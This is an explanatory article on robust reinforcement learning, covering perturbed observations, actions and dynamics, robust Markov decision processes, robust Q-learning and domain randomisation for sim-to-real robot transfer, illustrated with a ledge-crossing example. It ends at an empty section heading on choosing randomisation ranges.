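# Robust reinforcement learning against perturbed states, actions and dynamics

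## What can be perturbed, and what makes a policy robust?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, energy systems and financial trading. They often train the agent in a simulator because trial and error on a physical machine is expensive, but a simulator rarely captures every aspect of the machine. The trained agent then meets conditions that its training did not include, such as a drifting sensor, a weakened motor, a slippery floor or deliberate interference. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents that keep performing well under such conditions.

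In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Moos and colleagues (2022) define robustness as the ability to cope with variation or uncertainty in the environment, and add that researchers pursue it with respect to specific uncertainties. A walking robot may carry a heavier load without trouble and still fall over when one joint sensor is off by a few degrees, so calling a policy "robust" means little unless one specifies the perturbation and its size. An adaptive agent adjusts to each new environment, whereas a robust agent, as described in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022), must use a single policy across all of them.

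### The decision process

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives the current state s and chooses an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. The transition law P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each new state. It depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

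The agent's rule for choosing is its policy, π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. What it tries to maximise is the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. γ can be 1 in tasks that end after a limited number of steps.

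The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows π. It obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent may take and the states that may result. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Most learning algorithms estimate one or both of these from experience. Every such estimate depends on the transition law P, so an agent that trains under one law and acts under another has solved a different problem from the one it faces.

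### Three places where a perturbation can enter

Perturbations can affect more than the transition law. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, places a "disruptor" at each of three points in the loop between agent and environment. Driving a car gives an everyday example of each.

The first thing that can be perturbed is what the agent observes. The true state is s, but the agent receives an altered version s̃ and chooses its action from that. For example, a driver whose speedometer reads 10 km/h too low will go too fast, even though the car and the road have not changed. Schott and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, stress that such alterations do not change the system's true state. The alterations do harm only through the actions the agent then chooses.

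The agent's actions can also be perturbed, so that it chooses a but the environment carries out a different action ã. For example, when a car's steering is worn, the driver may turn the steering wheel far enough for the bend, but the front wheels turn less than intended. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, attribute this kind of perturbation to disturbances such as noise or an imperfect model of the machine.

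The last thing that can be perturbed is how the world responds to the agent's actions. Sight and steering both work, but the road is icy, so P itself has changed and the same pressure on the brake stops the car much later. Gu and colleagues list causes including wind, friction, human intervention and the gap between simulator and reality. The change can also be in the agent's own body. In one of their examples, a simulated robot's torso grows from 0.3 to 0.5 in length.

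The division between observation, action and dynamics faults is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will, so on their view all three faults occur in the environment. An action fault can be modeled as a change in dynamics. For example, a car whose wheels turn 8 degrees when the driver asks for 10 is equivalent to a car with perfect steering whose dynamics respond to a request for 10 as they would normally respond to 8. Observation faults can't be modeled this way because the policy no longer receives the state as its input, so they need a separate model, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP).

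Other lists include more kinds of perturbation. Gu and colleagues also perturb the reward that the agent observes, which can mislead the agent while it is learning but has no effect on a finished policy that no longer takes rewards as input. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds delays between sensing and acting, and semantic changes in how objects look or relate to the goal.

### The perturbation budget

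With no limit on the perturbation, robustness is hopeless: an opponent who may replace the whole camera image can make the agent do anything in its repertoire. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, usually written ε, that caps how far a perturbation may go. For observations a common form is

|s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i,

so that each sensor reading, or each pixel, may move by at most ε. For an image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, ε = 1/255 allows every pixel to shift by one level, a change that few people would notice. A budget on actions can take the same form, or it can cap the probability with which something replaces the chosen action. For dynamics, the budget limits the distance between the true transition law and the nominal one P₀, the law that the designer expected. The laws within that distance make up the uncertainty set. In practice the set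 is often just a range for some physical quantity, such as a mass between 1 and 3 kg.

Two perturbation budgets with the same ε may not be comparable, because a shift of 0.1 in a joint angle and a shift of 0.1 in a friction coefficient measure different quantities. The strength of an opponent also depends on when it can act. Gu and colleagues let their disruptors act at every step, once per episode (one complete run of the task) or at other intervals. An opponent that can choose a new perturbation at every step has more power than one that must choose a single change at the start.

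The budget does not specify who or what causes the perturbation. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) mentions both accidents, for instance in power grids and autonomous vehicles, and deliberate deception. A policy that performs acceptably under every perturbation within the budget handles both, as long as the budget includes the perturbations that actually occur. But accidents are seldom the most damaging perturbations the budget allows, so a designer concerned only with accidents may sacrifice performance to protect against an attacker who does not exist.

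### The ledge example

A problem with a single decision is enough to show what that payment looks like. An agent has to get past a gorge and can take one of two routes. The short route runs along a ledge and pays 10 if the agent crosses, −20 if it falls. The long route goes round the gorge and always pays 6. If p is the probability of a fall, the short route is worth

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p.

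In training p is 0.05. The short route is then worth 8.5, and an ordinary learning agent takes it.

Suppose the real ledge may be icier than the simulated one, so that p could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20. This range is the uncertainty set. A policy's nominal return is its return in the unperturbed environment, and its robust return is its lowest expected return over all permitted perturbations. The short route has a nominal return of 8.5 and a robust return of 4, which occurs at p = 0.20. The long route has 6 for both, so it is the robust choice, although its nominal return is 2.5 lower.

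The two routes have the same expected return when 10 − 30p = 6, which gives a fall probability p of about 0.133. If the engineer can guarantee that the fall probability on the ledge never exceeds this, the agent should take the ledge. The robust and ordinary policies are then the same, so robustness sacrifices no expected return. If the engineer thinks the probability could be as high as 0.20, the two policies differ. The only change between the two cases is the engineer's opinion of how bad the ice can get.

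### Worst case, average case and aversion to risk

Maximising the robust return is one of several goals a designer might set. J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π under perturbation ξ, where ξ₀ means no perturbation and U is the set of perturbations the budget allows. The table applies four goals to the ledge example.

| Goal | Formula | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
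| Nominal | max over π of J(π, ξ₀) | 8.5 | 6 | short |
| Average-case | max over π of E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a known distribution | 6.25 | 6 | short |
| Worst-case | max over π of min over ξ in U of J(π, ξ) | 4 | 6 | long |
| Risk-averse | max over π of CVaR(G) at level α | −5 | 6 | long |

The average-case row uses a mean fall probability of 0.125, which assumes that every value between 0.05 and 0.20 is equally likely. The short route is still slightly better. Two designers who agree on how likely a fall from the ledge might be can therefore choose different routes for the agent, because one averages over the possibilities and the other considers only the worst case.

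Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The table uses α = 0.1 and the nominal fall probability. Out of 100 crossings, 5 end in a fall, so the worst 10 are 5 falls at −20 and 5 safe crossings at 10, which average −5. The risk-averse agent avoids the ledge even though it treats the simulator as exact, because it guards against unlucky outcomes under known dynamics. The worst-case agent guards against errors in the simulator's dynamics. It assumes the worst transition law but still averages over the outcomes under that law, so its value for the short route is 4 rather than −20.

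Moos and colleagues note that the worst-case goal tends to be too conservative because it leaves out what the designer knows about how likely the perturbations are. They describe a compromise from optimisation theory called distributionally robust optimisation, which takes the worst case over a set of probability distributions instead of over single perturbations. A designer might accept that p can reach 0.20 on a bad day but be sure it averages no more than 0.10 over the year. The short route is then worth at least 7 on average, and the agent can take it.

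### The algorithms and test tasks

Real tasks have far too many states for anyone to work out values by hand, and deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to approximate them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the algorithms into value-based ones, which learn Q and act on it, and policy-based ones, which adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return. Many methods combine the two. Five algorithms account for most of the experiments on robustness:

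- DQN (deep Q-network) learns Q with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate, which suits tasks with a short menu of actions.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, by training a second network to output the action that Q rates highest.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update may move it.
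- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gets a similar restraint from a simpler rule that removes the incentive for large updates.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random.

None of the five has robustness as its stated aim. Robust methods mostly use them as base algorithms, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues still used PPO, TRPO and SAC this way in their online experiments.

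Experiments often use Atari or MuJoCo tasks. In Atari tasks, the agent plays old console video games from the screen image, using a small set of joystick moves. MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics simulator in which the agent controls simulated bodies such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, usually to move them forward. Atari is well suited to perturbing pixels, while MuJoCo allows all three kinds of perturbation, since an experimenter can add noise to the joint readings, tamper with the torques, or change the masses and friction.

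### Origins in robust control

The worst-case goal came to reinforcement learning from control engineering, where from the late 1970s theorists worked on controllers that stay stable when the mathematical model of the machine is wrong. One branch of that work, H-infinity control, treats model errors as a disturbance w and seeks the controller that minimises the largest possible ratio of error to disturbance. This amounts to a game over the total over time of z² − η²w², where z is the error and η sets how heavily the disturbance is penalised. The controller tries to minimise this total, and an imagined opponent chooses w to maximise it. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper of 2000 with a journal version in 2005, Morimoto and Doya replaced the imagined opponent with one that learns. An "actor" learns the control, a "disturber" learns the most damaging force, and a "critic"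 estimates the value function that guides them both. On a simplified, linear pendulum, the result matched the solution from H-infinity theory. They then trained a robust and a standard controller to swing up a simulated pendulum of 1 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both succeeded, the standard one in fewer swings. When the weight rose to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3, only the robust controller got the pendulum up. This test used one pendulum and one altered setting, so it does little more than demonstrate the idea. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to deep networks, again treating differences in friction and mass as extra forces. By 2026, Chen and colleagues had compared 17 robust methods under 273 settings of the perturbations. On average the robust methods did better than the standard ones, but both got markedly worse as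 the perturbations grew.

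## How can an agent plan for the worst dynamics in a set?

On a single ledge the worst transition law is easy to find, because it is the highest fall probability in the range. A task with thousands of states has a separate law for every state and action. The worst combination of them depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the worst combination. The robust Markov decision process is the standard model of this problem. It replaces the single law P with an uncertainty set U and asks for the policy with the highest robust return:

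max over π of min over P in U of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. Much of the early work described U by linear inequalities. According to Ou and Bi's *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), this made the computation heavy and the policies too cautious. The modern form dates from 2005, when Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* independently showed that a small change to the Bellman equation is enough to solve the problem.

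### The robust Bellman operator

Ordinary planning often uses value iteration. The planner starts from any guess V and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The robust version adds a minimum over laws:

V_new(s) = max over a of min over q in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ q(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here U(s,a) is the set of probability distributions allowed for the next state after action a in state s. The robust Bellman operator maps V to V_new.

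Repeating the rule converges to the same fixed point from any starting guess because the operator is a contraction. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state. Under any fixed action and law, their discounted expected values differ by at most γd, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the discount γ multiplies the gap. Taking the minimum over laws cannot widen this gap. The law that is worst for W gives a value under V at most γd higher, so the minimum for V is at most γd above the minimum for W, and the same holds with V and W exchanged. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap either, for the same reason. At γ = 0.9, ten rounds reduce an error of 10 to at most about 3.5, and a hundred rounds reduce it to at most about 0.0003.

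The contraction does not guarantee that this fixed point is the robust return, because the operator takes a separate minimum for each state and action. The two are equal only if a single law in U attains all those minima.

### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair, so that the transition probabilities for one pair do not restrict those for any other. The worst case for every pair can then occur at once. For these sets there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a result from the 2005 papers that *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) recounts.

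An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, so the laws for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, for instance through a shared budget. Ou and Bi explain the difference between sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets as a game against an imagined opponent who picks the law. The opponent sees the agent's action before picking if the set is sa-rectangular, but must pick before the agent acts if it is s-rectangular. In the s-rectangular case, the agent may gain by choosing its action at random.

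A small decision process from the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) can illustrate this. One action leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability p and otherwise to a bad state, worth 0. The other action has the two probabilities swapped. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, each action alone has a worst case of 0. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. In an sa-rectangular version of the set, the two actions' probabilities could vary independently, so both actions would lead to the bad state in the worst case and tossing a coin would not help.

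Rectangularity also means that an opponent who can change the transition law at every step can do no more harm than one who must fix it at the start, because a fixed law can already be as bad as possible in every state. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) find this equivalence in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that without rectangularity, even computing the robust return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time. The optimal policy may also have to be random and depend on past states and actions.

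Finding the worst dynamics can be hard when the uncertainty set links transition probabilities across states, as a logic puzzle shows. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the solver must choose truth values that make every clause true. In the corresponding task, the agent starts at a random clause and moves through its terms. The episode ends with a reward of 0 at the first true term, and the agent earns 1 if every term is false. The opponent sets the truth values through the transition probabilities, and the uncertainty set requires x to have the same value wherever it appears. The worst-case return is 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find the worst dynamics would also solve all such puzzles quickly. Under a rectangular set, x could be true in one clause and false in the next, which would make the puzzle trivial. Ou and Bi give a similar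 proof with clauses as states.

Planning with rectangular sets requires modest computation. Ho and colleagues developed algorithms for several s-rectangular sets that run orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

### The worst law in a total-variation ball

The inner minimum still has to be computed for every state and action. A common choice for U(s,a) is a ball of all laws within some radius ρ of the nominal law P₀, where ρ is the perturbation budget for the dynamics. The distance can be measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two laws' probabilities. This equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one law into the other.

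Let v(s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) be the worth of arriving at s′. An opponent who may move a total probability of ρ does the most damage by taking it from the outcomes with the highest worth and giving it to the one with the lowest. On the ledge, a radius of ρ = 0.15 lets the fall probability rise from 0.05 to 0.20, and the short route is worth

0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × (−20) = 4,

the robust return found earlier. The long route keeps its value of 6 only if the opponent may reweight outcomes that P₀ already allows but may not add new ones. If the opponent can also introduce a fall on the long route, that route is worth 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (−20) = 2.1, and the ledge becomes the robust choice again.

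The same minimum has a second form, its dual:

min over q of E_q[v] = max over η of { E₀[min(v, η)] − ρ(η − v_min) }

E₀ is the average under the nominal law, and v_min is the worth of the worst possible outcome. The number η acts as a cap. Raising it slightly increases the first term in proportion to the probability of outcomes worth more than η, and increases the deduction in proportion to ρ. The best cap is therefore the point where the probability of doing better has fallen to ρ, and the opponent takes away the probability above it. On the ledge the best cap is 10, which gives 8.5 − 0.15 × 30 = 4. The dual replaces a search over laws with a search over one number, and it needs only an average under P₀, which an agent can estimate from experience.

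Other distances lead to other balls. The table gives the radius at which each one first admits a fall probability of 0.20.

| Distance of q from P₀ | Formula | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the sum of absolute differences | 0.15 |
| Chi-square | Σ (q − P₀)² / P₀ | 0.47 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Σ q log(q / P₀) | 0.14 |

The short route has a value of 4 under all three, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it uses. The chi-square and Kullback-Leibler balls can only reweight outcomes that are possible under P₀, but a total variation ball can also add new outcomes unless an extra assumption rules them out.

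### Two ledges and one wind

Rectangular planning assumes that the worst dynamics can occur in every state at once. Suppose an agent must pass two gorges, and at each it can take a ledge or a longer way round. The gorges are scored separately, so a fall at the first does not end the trip. Wind raises the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.20 on one of the ledges, but nobody knows which.

| Routes taken | Rectangular worst case | Worst case with one wind |
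|---|---|---|
| Both short | 8 | 12.5 |
| One short, one long | 10 | 10 |
| Both long | 12 | 12 |

The rectangular planner assumes wind on both ledges, so it values the two short routes at 4 + 4 = 8 and takes the long routes for 12. But the wind can hit only one ledge, so the short routes return at least 4 + 8.5 = 12.5. The planner's robust return is therefore 0.5 too low, and if there is no wind it collects 12 instead of 17. The error grows with the number of ledges. With ten ledges and still only one wind, the short routes return at least 80.5, but the rectangular planner values them at 40 and takes the long routes for 60.

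*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) proposes building every transition law from a small number of shared factors, such as weather that affects many states. Each law is a weighted average of the factors, where the weights are known and only the factors are uncertain. If each factor can vary independently of the others, the set is r-rectangular. If the reward also does not depend on the next state, an optimal policy is deterministic and can be computed efficiently. In the paper's numerical examples, the resulting policy had better worst-case and nominal returns than the policy from an s-rectangular set.

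Later theory has made this remedy look less promising. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that s- and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman-type equation gives the robust return in full generality. For an r-rectangular set, such an equation works only under the condition on rewards, and then the set gives every policy the same robust return as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The gains in the 2018 examples are compatible with this result if the s-rectangular set used there was larger than necessary. The two-ledge example suggests why the factors don't help. A shared factor can make both ledges icy together, which the rectangular planner already plans for, but independent factors cannot represent a wind that can hit either ledge but never both.

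A set that can express this needs a different planning method. Grand-Clément's lecture notes cover several, including one called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". One way to handle such a limit is to add the relevant history to the state. Suppose the agent can tell after the first gorge whether the wind was blowing there. If it was, the second ledge is safe enough and worth 8.5. If it was not, the wind must be on the second ledge and the agent should go round for 6. Taking the first ledge then yields 12.5 in the first case and 14.5 in the second, so the robust return is 12.5. Adding history enlarges the state space, which grows quickly if the planner must track many such facts.

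### Learning from samples

So far, we have assumed that the planner knows P₀. A learning agent only has transitions sampled from P₀, but it needs averages under a worst-case distribution that it never samples from. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s,a) towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Robust Q-learning replaces that value with its worst-case average, which the agent estimates using the dual.

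For a chi-square ball, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, start from the dual

max over η of { η − √(1+ρ) × √( E₀[ (η − V(s′))₊² ] ) },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The square root causes trouble. A single transition gives an unbiased estimate of the average inside the root, but not of the root itself. If the squared term is 0 or 100 with equal probability, its average is 50 and the root of that is about 7.1, whereas the average of the two roots is 5. Mandal and colleagues get round this with the identity √z = min over u > 0 of z/(2u) + u/2. On the right-hand side z is no longer under a root, so single transitions suffice, and the algorithm learns u along with η.

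In each block, their algorithm freezes the current Q, fits η and u on one stretch of experience, and then fits a new Q on the next stretch. Freezing Q matters because approximating it with a limited class of functions can destroy the contraction. Earlier analyses had to assume that the contraction survives, whereas this one relies only on the contraction of the exact operator and holds for every γ below 1. Ignoring logarithms, on the order of 1/Δ⁶ steps are enough to come within Δ of the optimal robust Q, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. This upper bound assumes that the function class is rich enough, and real learning may be much faster.

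Robust fitted Q-iteration plans for the worst dynamics using a stored dataset. It repeatedly fits Q by regression to robust Bellman targets. A second function supplies the dual variables for all states and actions, which avoids a separate optimisation for each pair. The guarantees require the dataset to cover the relevant parts of the state space. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) adapts this method to an agent that gathers its own data. The algorithm keeps all value functions that fit the data to within a tolerance and acts on the most optimistic of them, which makes it explore.

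Robustness does not always increase the amount of data an agent needs. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Ghosh and colleagues list a lower bound of order H³ × min(H, 1/ρ) × SA/Δ² for total-variation balls of radius ρ, and an earlier algorithm that comes close to it. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.15, min(H, 1/ρ) is about 6.7, compared with 100 as ρ goes to zero. Roughly, the worst dynamics shift so much probability to bad outcomes at every step that the distant future matters less, so the agent has less to learn about it.

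This saving depends on the agent being able to observe the relevant outcomes. If the ball contains outcomes that never occur in training, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, and Ghosh and colleagues exclude that case by assumption. Their bounds for the Kullback-Leibler ball, as printed, cannot both hold on the same scale, because the upper bound goes to zero as the radius does, while the lower bound grows without limit.

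### Two recent experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested their method on a pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance with a torque of −2, 0 or 2. An actuator fault reverses each nonzero torque with probability p. The fault affects the action, but the method models it as a change in dynamics within the chi-square ball. They trained the agent with p = 0.10 and a ball of radius 0.25, which covers every p up to 0.25, since (0.25 − 0.10)² / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.25.

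All agents started from the same 150,000 steps of ordinary deep Q-learning. One copy then continued ordinary training, while two others switched to robust targets, each representing η and u in a different way. The test covered ten random seeds not used for tuning, with 100 episodes each. At p = 0 and 0.05, the agents differed little. At p = 0.25, the robust agents scored 129 and 125 points more than the ordinary one, with 95% intervals of about 95 to 164 and 86 to 165.

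The gain is clear for this fault, but the agents were tested on exactly the fault the ball was built around, and the comparison included no other robust method. The fault also had to occur in training, because a chi-square ball of any radius contains no reversals if the nominal reversal probability is 0. The convergence theorem covers only linear approximation, so it does not apply to the networks.

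Ghosh and colleagues used CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and can earn a maximum return of 500. They trained a version of their algorithm with a total-variation ball for 500 episodes at radii of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The tests replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, weakened the push, or changed the pole's length, with three seeds and 20 episodes per setting. The comparison included DQN, a non-robust algorithm called GOLF, and a version of GOLF with the same extra network as the robust agent but a radius of 0. This last agent is a control that separates the effect of the radius from that of a larger model.

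With poles from a quarter to twice the normal length, the robust agent's score stayed near 500, while the best non-robust agent's ranged from about 330 to 480. When the push was 40% to 80% weaker, the robust agent scored roughly 150 to 400, and DQN scored less than about 260. When the push was 40% to 50% weaker, the robust agent typically beat the GOLF agents by only 5% to 15%. With moderate rates of random actions, it scored 15% to 30% higher than the best non-robust agent other than DQN.

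These results are harder to connect to the theory than the pendulum results. A random action in CartPole is wrong half the time, so even fully random control is only 0.5 away from the nominal law in total variation, and a radius of 0.6 covers it. But CartPole's physics is deterministic, so a weaker push always moves the cart to a slightly different position than the nominal push would. The two laws then have no outcome in common, so their distance is 1, the maximum, however small the change in force. Changing the pole's length has the same effect, and no radius in the sweep covers either change. The robust agent still did better under these changes, but its guarantee doesn't explain why.

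### Choosing the radius

Ghosh and colleagues chose the radius by nominal performance, which led to 0.6 for the tests with random actions and 0.5 for the other two. For the setting that controls how strictly the algorithm enforces the dual, they picked the value that gave the best result under each kind of perturbation, so part of the tuning used the tests themselves. They also note that larger shifts usually call for a larger radius in training, but a designer who follows that advice has to know the size of the shift in advance.

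If the designer can specify the fault, its probability determines the radius, as in the pendulum experiment. The designer can also choose the radius from data, making the set large enough to contain the true dynamics with, say, 95% confidence. In the ledge example, the agent should take the ledge if the radius is below 0.083, where 8.5 − 30ρ = 6, and go round if it is above. If an engineer observes 5 falls in 100 crossings, a standard 95% interval for the fall probability extends to about 0.11. That is 0.06 above the nominal 0.05, so the agent should take the ledge. With 1 fall in 20 crossings, the estimate is still 0.05, but the interval extends to 0.25. The radius is then 0.20, and the agent should go round.

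The engineer has to choose the confidence level, and in the larger example a level of 99% would put the upper end of the interval close to the point where the route changes. The interval accounts only for chance variation in crossings of the ledge under the test conditions. If the engineer tested in summer and the agent will work in winter, more summer crossings will narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to the winter fall probability. The engineer then has to judge how much worse the ice could be.

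## When does training on a randomised simulator transfer to the real machine?

An engineer who doesn't know how icy the ledge will be can vary the ice in the simulator. Domain randomisation draws the simulator's settings at random and trains one policy to maximise average return across all the draws. Because it does not search for the worst transition law, it works with ordinary learning algorithms and any simulator whose settings the engineer can change. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) proposed that if the simulator varies enough, the real world may be just one more variant for the trained model.

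### What the simulator draws, and when

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table to a target. Before each episode, the simulator draws a set of physical settings μ from a distribution ρ. The arm attempts the task under those settings, and the learning algorithm uses the outcome to update the policy. Over many episodes the policy approaches the solution of

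max over π of E[J(π, μ)], with μ drawn from ρ,

where J(π, μ) is the expected return under μ. This is the average-case goal. The policy does not receive μ as an input, because a robot at work has no way to look up the friction of the table in front of it.

Peng and colleagues varied 95 settings. The table gives the main kinds.

| Setting | Range | New draw |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times the default | every episode |
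| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default | every episode |
| Puck mass | 0.1 to 0.4 kg | every episode |
| Puck friction | 0.1 to 5 | every episode |
| Table height | 0.73 to 0.77 m | every episode |
| Time between actions | 0.04 s plus a random delay averaging 1 to 8 ms | every step |
| Sensor noise | 5% of each reading's usual spread | every step |

Masses, damping and friction were sampled on a logarithmic scale. For a link mass between 0.25 and 4 times the default, half the samples then fall below the default, compared with only a fifth under uniform sampling.

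Properties of the machine, such as friction, stay the same for a whole episode, while noise and delays change at every step. An agent can therefore work out the friction during an episode, but it cannot predict the next delay.

For tasks that use a camera, the simulator can also vary the scene's appearance. Tobin and colleagues randomly chose new textures, lights, camera angles and up to ten distracting objects for every training image. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, with no attempt at realism.

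### Average return on the ledge

Suppose the simulator draws the fall probability uniformly from 0 to 0.20. The average is 0.10, so the short route is worth 10 − 30 × 0.10 = 7, and the randomised learner takes it. The worst-case planner considers only 0.20, which makes the short route worth 4, so it takes the long route, which is worth 6. The randomised learner earns 2 less than the planner if the real fall probability is 0.20, but 2.5 more if it is 0.05.

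Randomisation makes an agent cautious only when the average draw is bad enough. The two routes tie at a fall probability of 0.133, so the learner switches to the long route once the range extends beyond about 0.27. The planner switches as soon as the range extends beyond 0.133. The learner's choice also depends on how the draws are spread within the range. If most were close to 0.20, it too would take the long route.

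### Why memory matters

Now suppose the agent can find out how icy the ledge is before it chooses a route. It takes the ledge when the fall probability is below 0.133, which happens in two-thirds of the draws. The fall probability in those draws averages 0.067, so the average return from the ledge is 8. In the remaining third, the agent goes round and gets 6. Compared with always taking the ledge, knowing the conditions raises the average return from 7 to 7.33 and the worst case from 4 to 6. The example assumes that getting the information doesn't reduce the agent's return, as it would if the agent had to fall to learn how icy the ledge was.

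A policy can gather such information if it has a memory. Peng and colleagues used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. If a push moves the puck less than usual, the summary can reflect the higher friction, and the policy can push harder next time. The network learns to do this without the engineer specifying which settings to estimate. If the engineer instead trained a separate module to predict μ and pass it to the policy, they would have to decide in advance which settings matter. A second network, used only during training to estimate Q, does receive the true settings, which makes its feedback to the policy less noisy.

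Another design uses two policies. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy that receives the simulator's settings. A student policy that receives only recent sensor readings then learns to imitate the teacher. The student controls the real humanoid robot. During training, the simulator varied friction, mass, motor strength and control delay, and applied random pushes to the robot.

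A recurrent policy has features of both robust and adaptive agents, because its weights are the same on every machine but its behaviour changes with what it has observed.

### Early transfers to real robots, 2017 to 2019

Tobin and colleagues tested randomising the simulator's appearance for object detection. They trained a network on labelled simulated images to predict an object's position, and standard motion-planning software moved the arm, so no part of the system used reinforcement learning. On 480 real webcam images the average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in the simulator. The robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in cluttered scenes. Accuracy dropped markedly when training used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving distracting objects out of training raised the error on real scenes that contained them from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

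Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning and tested the policies on a real arm, with little effort to match the simulator to it.

| Policy | Success in simulator | Success on real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomised | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, but given the last eight states and actions, randomised | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomised | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, not randomised | 51% | 0% | 10 |

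The effect of randomisation is clear even with so few trials. The benefit of memory is less certain, because the 22-point difference between the LSTM and the memoryless policy is only about one and a half times its standard error. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which made it slide more easily, the LSTM still succeeded in 91% of trials.

They also retrained the LSTM with one setting held constant at a time. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with constant link masses, 48% with constant puck friction, 29% with a constant time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Varying only masses and friction would therefore have left out the two settings that mattered most. Each test had between 12 and 27 trials.

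In 2018, OpenAI applied the method to a robot hand by varying the size, mass and friction of the objects it had to manipulate, and the policy transferred to the physical hand (Liu and David, *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, 2026). *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) lists this project among those that used recurrent policies and needed no further training on the real machine. OpenAI's 2019 work, in which the hand manipulated a Rubik's cube, introduced randomisation ranges that widen automatically.

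### Choosing the ranges

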